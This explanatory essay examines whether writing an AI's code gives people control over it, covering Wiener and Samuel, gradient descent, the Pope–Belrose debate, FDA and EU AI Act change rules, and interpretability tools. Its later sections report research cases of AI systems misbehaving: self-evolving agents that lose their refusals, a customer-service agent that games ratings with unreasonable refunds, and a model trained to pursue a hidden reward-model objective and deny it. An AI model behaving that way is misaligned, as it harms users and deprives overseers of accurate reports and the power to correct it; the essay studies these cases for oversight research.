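# Human oversight of AI systems that learn and act beyond what their designers foresaw

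## Does writing a machine's code give people control over it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system and have the authority to correct or stop it. Many people think this oversight is secure because AI is software. They reason that the system does what its programmers told it to do, because the programmers wrote the code, and that the programmers can change the instructions whenever they dislike the result.

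In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do go beyond some of the limits of their designers, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He attributed to "the man in the street" the belief that a machine puts out only what people have put in. From this, he wrote, people often infer that a man-made machine must stay subject to man, its operation "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy". Wiener wanted readers to reject both the belief and the inference.

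Code is the text of instructions that a programmer writes and a computer carries out. In an ordinary program, such as one that calculates a payroll, the code fixes the result for every input, and another programmer can read it to find out why a payslip was wrong. Today's AI systems also contain code, but much of it is there to run a neural network, a very large calculation in which numbers pass through many layers of multiplication and addition. The network's output is determined by its weights, often many billions of numbers, which are set by training, an automatic process that adjusts them to improve a score. Researchers call the trained result a model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, with little or no human input between the steps. The overseer is the person, team or, in some schemes, other AI system that watches the system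 and may correct or stop it.

Nobody in 1960 had a network of that size, but Wiener could already point to a program that had set some of its own parameters and learned to beat the man who wrote it.

### The checkers program

The program played checkers (draughts) on an IBM 704 computer. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who studied machine learning in his spare time, wrote it and published the results in the company's journal in July 1959. He picked checkers because the rules are simple but nobody could calculate the game to its end. He estimated that a full exploration would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

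So the program looked only a few moves ahead. It gave each position it could reach a score, then worked backwards through the tree of moves on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures some property of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a number for how much that property counts. Changing the w's can change which position the program chooses, even though its code stays the same. Suppose position A rates 3 for freedom of movement and 0 for control of the centre, while position B rates 1 and 2. If movement counts double, A scores 6 and B scores 4, so the program chooses A. If the centre counts double instead, A scores 3 and B scores 5, so it chooses B.

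For the learning experiments, Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction (a way of preferring quick wins to slow ones) and a redundant, incomplete list of properties he thought relevant to the game. He did not know the right weight for each property and did not supply one. For most of them, he also left open whether having more was good or bad. The program adjusted the weights from experience. As Wiener describes the principle, the machine stops playing from time to time, works out which weighting would have best fitted the won games as against the lost and drawn ones, and then plays on with that weighting. According to Samuel, the program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine play to learn to play better than he did. Wiener says 10 to 20. Samuel also chose not to give it standard openings or other human playing knowledge, so its improvement did not come from expert moves he had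 supplied.

Samuel himself fixed the sign given to a lead in pieces, so the program always had to treat a lead as good. He noted that if the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away. He called the sign, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. A person therefore set the program's goal and listed the factors it could consider, and the program worked out how much weight to give each factor.

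Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel still had some control, since he could switch off the computer, shorten the list or reverse the sign. But he could no longer predict the program's moves or judge them better than it did. The program was not a master player, either. Wiener found it clumsy in the endgame, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says its fame gave people the false impression that checkers was a "solved" game, so researchers largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. The example is good evidence that a programmer can fail to foresee what his own program will do, but much weaker evidence that he can't stop it.

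### Too late to interfere

Wiener had a separate argument for the harder conclusion, based on time. He granted that people may never build a machine whose behaviour they cannot comprehend sooner or later. But if the machine works faster than its makers can follow, he argued, they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit the wall before the driver can recognise the danger and stop.

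The power to act is also not enough without information. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a neurological disorder. A patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand up, because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. In the same way, Wiener wrote, people who can turn off a machine may not know "until too late, when to turn it off".

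Wiener's most everyday example involves no learning. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier. Every instruction came from people, and the program did exactly what they had asked. Wiener expected the same trouble, at far higher stakes, if anyone trained a machine to direct a nuclear war. The machine would have to learn from war games because it could not draw on real experience of such a war. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised that people who cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

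### Samuel's answer

Samuel replied in Science on 16 September 1960, defending the belief that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

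His position is consistent, even though his own program had beaten him. He wrote the rule for adjusting the weights and the rule produced the weights, so everything in them came from him and from the games played, in the sense that a theorem is already contained in its axioms. The British mathematician Alan Turing had addressed this idea in 1950, when he answered a remark that Ada Lovelace made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him. He blamed the contrary view on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it,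 but might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

Samuel gives a good answer to the question of where a machine's aims come from, but he doesn't address whether anyone knows what the derived intentions are, or finds out in time. Everything he wrote could be true of the bottle factory, and its owner would still go bankrupt. Judging by this exchange, the two men were mostly arguing past each other, because Samuel denied that machines have a will of their own and Wiener's cases didn't require one.

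Neither the argument nor the next twenty years changed Samuel's mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of the machine are only those of human stupidity in material form. This seems a fair verdict on the computers of those two decades. But most of them ran instructions that people had written step by step, so their record provides little evidence about machines that learn.

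A passage in Samuel's 1959 paper also limits how far his defence reaches. It describes a "Neural-Net Approach", which would start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment. Samuel expected this to lead in time to general-purpose learning machines. He chose instead to build a highly organised system that could learn only certain things, which he considered far more efficient and the only practicable option at the time. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is most plausible for that kind of system, because a person had chosen nearly everything the program could consider, but today's large models descend from the neural-net approach.

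### The claim today, and its parts

The belief that writing a machine's code gives people control over it still has appeal. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against fears of AI, and AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes its central passage. Andreessen argued that evolution has not primed AI to struggle for survival. He described AI as mathematics and code running on computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and called the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He treated the fear as close to superstition and descended from Frankenstein. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), quoting the same passage, suggested that such stories presumably exist to make people take the risks of powerful new technologies seriously.

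Andreessen was arguing against the idea of a machine that spontaneously turns hostile, and his point about evolution deserves an answer on its own terms. But control differs from the other items on his list. Who built, owns and uses a system are matters of record, while whether anyone controls it depends on what they know and can do when control is needed. A driver who hits a patch of ice may lose control of the car for a few seconds while still owning and using it.

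Andreessen's sentence and the belief that Wiener attacked both run together three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Authorship: what the system does is what people put into it.
- Inspection and foresight: people can look inside the system, understand what they find, and tell beforehand what it will do.
- Intervention: people can step in at any time and change the outcome.

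People who think writing a machine's code gives them control over it reason that they know what they wrote, so they can foresee what the machine will do, and so they can step in when they need to. Turing disputed the first inference, because a person can write a rule without knowing its consequences. Wiener disputed the second, because people may understand what the machine is doing too late to step in.

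People control many things they did not write. A shepherd has no access to a dog's mind, but he manages the dog well enough by training it, knowing its habits and keeping the gate shut. The fact that no human chose an AI's weights is therefore not enough to show that it escapes human control. But the shepherd has advantages that an overseer of AI may lack: he is cleverer than the dog, he can see what it is doing, and its mistakes usually unfold slowly enough for him to intervene.

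### What effective oversight requires

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) examine when oversight is effective, a question they argue researchers had paid too little attention to. They define human oversight as supervision of a system by one or more people who are usually entitled to change how it runs or its outcomes. Its main purpose, they argue, is to reduce risk, and it does so if the overseer meets four conditions.

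Causal power means that the person can affect the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot has it if the stop button works. If the button is broken, the worker has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

Epistemic access means knowing enough about a situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognize a risk and identify which action would reduce it. An experienced doctor is more likely than a novice to notice that a diagnostic program has misdiagnosed a patient, even if both have the same right to overrule it.

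Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The oversight will then fail even if the controls and displays are excellent.

A person has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A recruiter who must correct a hiring program's unfair rankings, but must also invite only the strongest-looking applicants, has a reason to let an unfair ranking stand.

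Effectiveness in this sense comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. An admissions office may need only the right to disregard a recommendation, while a robot arm needs a brake. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, which they summarise as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this account, if an organisation puts a human "in the loop" as a formality, and that person cannot tell what the system is doing or cannot change it, the person is not morally responsible for what follows, even if their job description says they are.

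Wiener's ataxia patient has causal power without epistemic access, and the owner of the bottle factory gains epistemic access six months late. Sterz and colleagues count time pressure among the things that undermine their conditions for effective oversight, rather than making timing a separate condition. Someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not have time to understand it, and an override available for a split second may close before anyone can press the button. For AI systems that act quickly and over many steps, it makes sense to include time in the definition. Oversight is then effective when the overseer knows enough, in time, and has the power to change the outcome.

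By this standard, writing the code gives people some control, though less than Andreessen's sentence suggests. It gives them causal power, since whoever holds a running program's code can usually stop or change the program. It gives them epistemic access only to the extent that the code, rather than the weights, explains the behaviour. It doesn't affect whether the person on duty is paying attention or wants to do the job.

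## How much of an AI's behaviour did its designers write?

The people who build a large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots and agents, write or choose four things, but the model's weights come from training. They design the architecture, which sets how many layers the network has and how numbers pass between them. They write the training objective, the formula that turns each output into a score. They select the data, a vast quantity of text and, later, example answers and people's ratings of answers. They also write the software around the model, such as the program that passes it a user's request, connects it to a web browser and blocks some actions until a person approves them.

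Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picked one word over another. He credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". According to Amodei, developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these. He compares developers to a gardener whose choice of species, water, sunlight and trellis roughly settles where a plant will grow, but not its exact shape.

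Developers write some of an AI system's rules directly, as ordinary code. If the surrounding software requires a person's approval before any payment, that rule applies whatever the model's weights are. Developers also steer the model's behaviour quite closely in the later stages of training. If they want it to refuse requests for malicious code, they write or commission examples of refusals. But these examples only show the behaviour the developers want, so they have to test the model to find out whether training produced it.

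### Training a single weight

A person can carry out gradient descent, the usual training method, by hand on a model with one weight. The model, y = wx, multiplies its input x by its weight w to produce its output y. The only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer, or target, of 6. The programmer also needs a loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, which here is the squared error, (wx − 6)². The weight starts at 1, so the first output is 2 and the loss is 16.

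The next step is to work out how fast the loss changes as the weight rises. This rate is the gradient, and calculus gives it as 2(wx − 6)x. At a weight of 1, it comes to 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss. The program then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the gradient times a step size that the programmer has chosen, here 0.1:

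new w = w − 0.1 × gradient = 1 + 1.6 = 2.6

When the weight is 2.6, the output is 5.2 and the gradient is −3.2, so the weight moves to 2.92. The next step moves it to 2.984. Each step covers four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3.

The programmer typed a formula, an example, a starting weight and a step size, but not the 3. Those choices affect what the program learns. With a step size of 0.3, the weight would jump to 5.8, then to −0.92, and would swing further from 3 with each step.

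Samuel's view that a machine puts out only what people put into it fits this case well, since anyone can divide 6 by 2 and see that the weight will end up at 3. A language model has billions of weights, and the same rule adjusts all of them together, each according to its own gradient. Their final values follow from the code, the data and the random starting point as strictly as the 3 does. But the only way to work them out is to run the training, and a person who reads them afterwards sees only a long list of numbers.

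### Addition on a circle

Researchers did work out what the numbers inside one small network were for. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained the network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 makes 37. They gave it the answers to about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it did little more than memorise them. After thousands more passes through the same sums, it also became accurate on sums it had not been trained on.

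A programmer would write this in one line: add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network's weights carry out a different method. They turn each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network represents the point by its cosine and sine. It then combines the points for the two numbers by identities from school trigonometry:

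cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

This gives the point for a + b. Totals above 112 need no special treatment because they wrap around the circle. Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer.

A single circle would be unreliable, since some wrong answers score very close to the maximum. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of k, including 14 and 35. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 when k is 14, almost as high as the correct answer, 37, but it scores −0.990 when k is 35. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and 37 has clearly the highest total.

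The network's code contains no instruction to place numbers on a circle or to use those identities. It specifies the same general-purpose steps that a network of this type uses to process language. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the method from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input. To check their account, they deleted parts of the calculation. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the components of the five circles, but did not fall when they removed the rest.

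Even the training data does not determine which method a network will learn. Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same sums could learn different ways of doing modular addition if their settings or random starting weights differed slightly.

The designers could be sure they got the behaviour they wanted, because a computer can check all 12,769 sums in a moment. But nobody can list every request people will make of a chatbot, let alone the right response to each.

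### "AI is easy to control"

In late 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They base their argument on developers' ability to read every weight, change any of them and run gradient descent on them directly, which nobody can do to a person. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having written the weights.

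Pope and Belrose argue that developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child, in passages quoted by Steven Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parents have to shape a child from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and children often do the exact opposite of what their parents tell them. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, an algorithm could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they wanted. Pope and Belrose write that developers can already do this with an AI. Developers also control everything the AI sees, and they can repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting its memory each time so that it can't adapt to them. Pope and Belrose add that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind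 the plan, because training could reuse that circuitry to improve the AI's performance.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that developers can view all the weights and activations of a language model and adjust the weights by gradient descent, which nobody could do with the brain of a mouse. But he says that if a model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take him decades of work. By contrast, designers can find out fairly quickly why an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually thin air, and programmers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain an odd behaviour within minutes. Byrnes thinks neither the access to models nor the difficulty of explaining them should by itself make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. His estimate of decades may be too long. Kaj Sotala, in a comment on the post,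 expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous set of tools for such questions in less than ten years.

Nate Soares (2023) made a similar objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, though he admitted he had only skimmed the essay. He called access to a model's weights a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. He thought interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, was closing that gap too slowly.

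Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that an optimiser that works directly on the weights steers a system better than one that can only influence it from outside, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

Pope is right about that. In the one-weight model, the program reached 3 without anyone having to understand why. But gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training data, and quite different models can have the same loss. Suppose a model has two inputs and two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data both inputs are always 2 and the target is 6. Any two weights that add up to 3 then give a loss of zero. If the weights start at 1 and 0, gradient descent takes them to 2 and 1, but if they start at 0 and 1, they end at 1 and 2. Both models fit the training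 data perfectly, but when the inputs are 2 and 0, the first outputs 4 and the second outputs 2.

Sam Marks, another AI researcher, described a realistic case of this in a comment below Byrnes's post. Suppose that throughout training, users press the thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy. A model that tries to make users happy will then get the same reward as a model that tries to get the button pressed. Marks thought it was not obvious which of the two models would result from training.

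Developers can fix the problem by adding examples in which the two things differ, if they think to do so. Otherwise, they would have to spot the difference in the weights. That is easy with two weights, but with billions they would need the understanding that Soares said was missing. So access to the weights gives developers a powerful way to correct faults they know about, but helps much less with faults they haven't thought of.

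Byrnes also objected that the essay assumes the system stays the same between experiments. He expects the most powerful future AI to learn more like a brain, with weights that keep changing while it works. Once such a system has done anything, even read the morning newspaper, its developers can no longer be sure that their earlier experiments apply to it.

Belrose answered that developers could make the learning part of the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. They could also cut its reasoning short, force it to explain itself in human language or roll it back to an earlier state. She granted that this kind of learning is less stable, but argued that instability harms a system's abilities as well as its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). She asked for a specific reason to think that alignment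 would suffer significantly more, and in ways that developers would not notice in training and testing.

### Systems that keep learning after release

Most released language models keep the same weights while people use them. An agent built on such a model can still change, because it may save notes on past tasks, write its own tools or rearrange the steps of its work. Some research systems retrain their own weights as well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether changes of these kinds make an agent less safe. They describe the process with an update rule:

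θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the agent's current parts: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps). τ is the record of what the agent did on a task, and r is the feedback it received. The rule f uses all three to produce the updated parts, θ′. Designers write f and supply the initial parts, but after a thousand tasks the agent also depends on a thousand records that no designer saw in advance.

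The memory experiments show most directly that an agent's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. In one of them, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software repair tasks for three rounds and distil strategies from the experience. They then asked it for harmful code. Without the strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and produced harmful code for 0.6 per cent. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent and produced harmful code for 20.6 per cent. The comparison doesn't rule out that any long stretch of coding advice would have had some of this effect.

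Another agent handled simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but the change can be traced to a single event in the logs.

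For a broader comparison, Shao and colleagues wrote the agent's memories themselves, making up 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which past successes pointed towards a harmful shortcut. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, and no model did so without the memories. In one case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the cases to elicit the shortcut, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

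Tools that the agents wrote themselves also led to unsafe behaviour. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks file archives. The second introduced a hazard, such as an archive that might contain a path into the computer's system files. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models refused to turn the project into a tool in only 7.28 per cent of cases.

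Further training also made models less safe. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested did worse on safety tests after training on data it had generated itself. They also ran one such method themselves, called Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Testing the model every ten steps, they found that its safety declined gradually, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, researchers deliberately train a model on bad examples and the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. A different agent, which operated a computer and had avoided phishing websites, began to click on them after training on tasks it chose itself.

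In the workflow experiment, an automatic optimiser rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its score on programming problems. It settled on the harmless-looking method of generating three answers independently and combining them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers. Given a request for malicious software, it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed text to simulate this.

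The researchers tried some simple repairs. They told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself, and they told the combining step to pay attention to safety. Both repairs helped, but neither restored the agent to where it had started:

| What changed | Measure | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
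| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

An extra round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only slightly, from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. The best result came from an explicit instruction to check outside software for danger, which raised the most cautious model's refusal rate from 7.28 to 69.0 per cent.

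These experiments partly meet Belrose's demand. Each process selected for task performance and had no term for safety, so safety could fall while performance rose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may well differ for current ones, but the designers of any update rule without a safety term face the same problem. On the other hand, Shao and colleagues found the declines with fairly ordinary tests, which supports Belrose's view that developers can include learning in their experiments. But developers would have to test often. The refund agent, for example, would have passed a safety check at round 50 and failed it at round 60.

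### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face this difficulty whenever they approve a product that will change. Requiring a new approval for every update delays useful corrections, but if no update needs approval, the product in use may end up very different from the one the regulator examined. American and European law both let developers describe certain changes in advance and have them assessed with the original product.

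The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of a program that flags possible strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require the maker to test each version on scans reserved for that purpose, and to release it only if it misses no more strokes than the previous version. Once the FDA approved the plan, the maker would not need a new application for each version that passed.

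A modification outside the plan comes under the ordinary rules. The maker must judge whether it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness and, if so, apply to the FDA before releasing it. This works less well for unintended side effects than for deliberate changes. For example, a new version might pass every planned test but miss more strokes in a group of patients the tests left out. The law allows the FDA to require that a plan include notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan, but nobody can report a fault until someone discovers it.

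The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting one on the market, to show that it meets requirements such as those for accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Providers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

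Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose a ranking system learns from recruiters' choices and after some months begins to mark down people who have taken career breaks. The provider planned the learning, but not this result. On a natural reading, the exception would not protect the provider, which would need a new assessment if the drift affected compliance. An unforeseen change that affected neither compliance nor purpose would not require one.

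Other rules in the Act could reveal such a drift. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system learns from next. Recruiters who mostly interview the applicants at the top of the list could easily create such a loop. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. For changes nobody foresaw, this monitoring duty probably matters more than Article 43(4), because a provider who never compares this year's rankings with last year's will not know that a new assessment is due.

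## Can overseers read what a model has learned?

An overseer can detect changes in a system by comparing its outputs from one year to the next, but only in the cases somebody thought to compare. An overseer who could read the weights as a programmer reads code would not have to wait for a bad output. But as Soares objected to Pope and Belrose, having the weights does not mean being able to read them.

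Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the kind of research that uncovered the circles in the modular addition network, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. One of the field's early successes came in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting readable concepts from language models with billions of weights. But Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that behaves well in training while pursuing a different aim.

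### One neuron, many concepts

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. They are hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A high value for neuron 41, for example, might mean that the text is about chemistry or about something unrelated. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to represent more concepts than the networks had neurons. In these networks, each concept had its own direction, a particular combination of values across several neurons. Researchers call this way of fitting in extra concepts superposition.

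Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

Paris = (1, 0)

chemistry = (−0.5, 0.87)

sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the first neuron's value, which changes for all three concepts. Chemistry and sarcasm are each spread over both neurons. A reader can score a concept by multiplying the activations by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results. A text about Paris alone gives activations of (1, 0), which score 1 for Paris and −0.5 for each of the others. If the reader ignores negative scores, the reading is right. A text about Paris and chemistry gives (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two concepts scores 0.5, half what it should. When all three concepts occur together, the activations cancel out and every concept scores 0.

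A network can work despite these errors because any one text involves only a few of the concepts it has learned. A person trying to read the network must also find the directions, because nobody supplies a list of them.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A linear probe looks for one direction at a time. To build a probe for harmful intent, a researcher collects requests, labels each as harmful or harmless, and records the model's activations on them. An ordinary statistical fit then finds the numbers v in

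score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + b

where each h is an activation and b is a constant. This has almost the same form as Samuel's score for a checkers position. The probe takes in the activations for a new request and puts out one number for the concept the researcher chose. It is cheap, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. It may also pick up information that the network holds but never uses.

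Sparse autoencoders look for many directions at once, without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations, and it works in two steps:

f = φ(Ah + a)

ĥ = Bf + b

The first step turns the activations h into a much longer list of features, f, and the function φ sets most of them to zero. The second step rebuilds an approximate copy of the activations, ĥ, from that list. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the constants a and b so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies an autoencoder that expands 768 activations into 24,576 features for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it. The overseer gets a short list of labelled features for each piece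 of text. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder that used the three directions above would reproduce the activations for Paris alone perfectly. For Paris and chemistry together, it would produce (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), losing half of the activity. An overseer also can't learn from the list of features what later layers do with each one, and the labels are another model's guesses.

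A deeper doubt is whether the features belong to the model at all. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check them against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features were known, and they recovered only 9 per cent of them. Ladner and Althoff point out that autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features, and that those trained on networks with random weights get readability scores similar to those trained on real models. A random network has learned nothing, so readable labels are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

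Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how the features lead to an answer. They replace the layers that are hardest to read with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's output instead of its input. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the largest contributions as a diagram. They can then suppress a feature in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

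Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. As with the modular addition network, nobody had programmed this procedure. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

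A diagram of this kind covers a single prompt. It leaves out whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and it does not explain why the network drew on particular earlier words at each step. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### An audit with a planted objective

Overseers need to know whether these tools help people find faults they were not told about. Researchers call a search for a model's hidden or unintended aims an alignment audit. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which one group planted an objective in a model and four other teams tried to work out what it was.

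The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training to imitate human judgement. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Only the documents connected the 52 behaviours, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models liked. They also trained it not to admit having this aim.

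Each auditing team had to explain the cause of one odd behaviour and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded all had access to a sample of the training data, and each made its breakthrough by finding the few documents about reward models' errors. The team without access to the data failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched through the sparse-autoencoder features that became active. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This weakened the case that the first result had seemed to make for using features to extract knowledge that does not appear in a model's answers.

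Sparse autoencoders did have an advantage in a harder case, where a model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text returns other recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. Some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

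Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the problem was unusually tidy. Anthropic points out that auditors can't expect a small set of documents to explain everything wrong with a real model. The clearest practical lesson is that an outside auditor who can only question a model may lack the evidence that mattered most here.

### Do they beat simpler methods?

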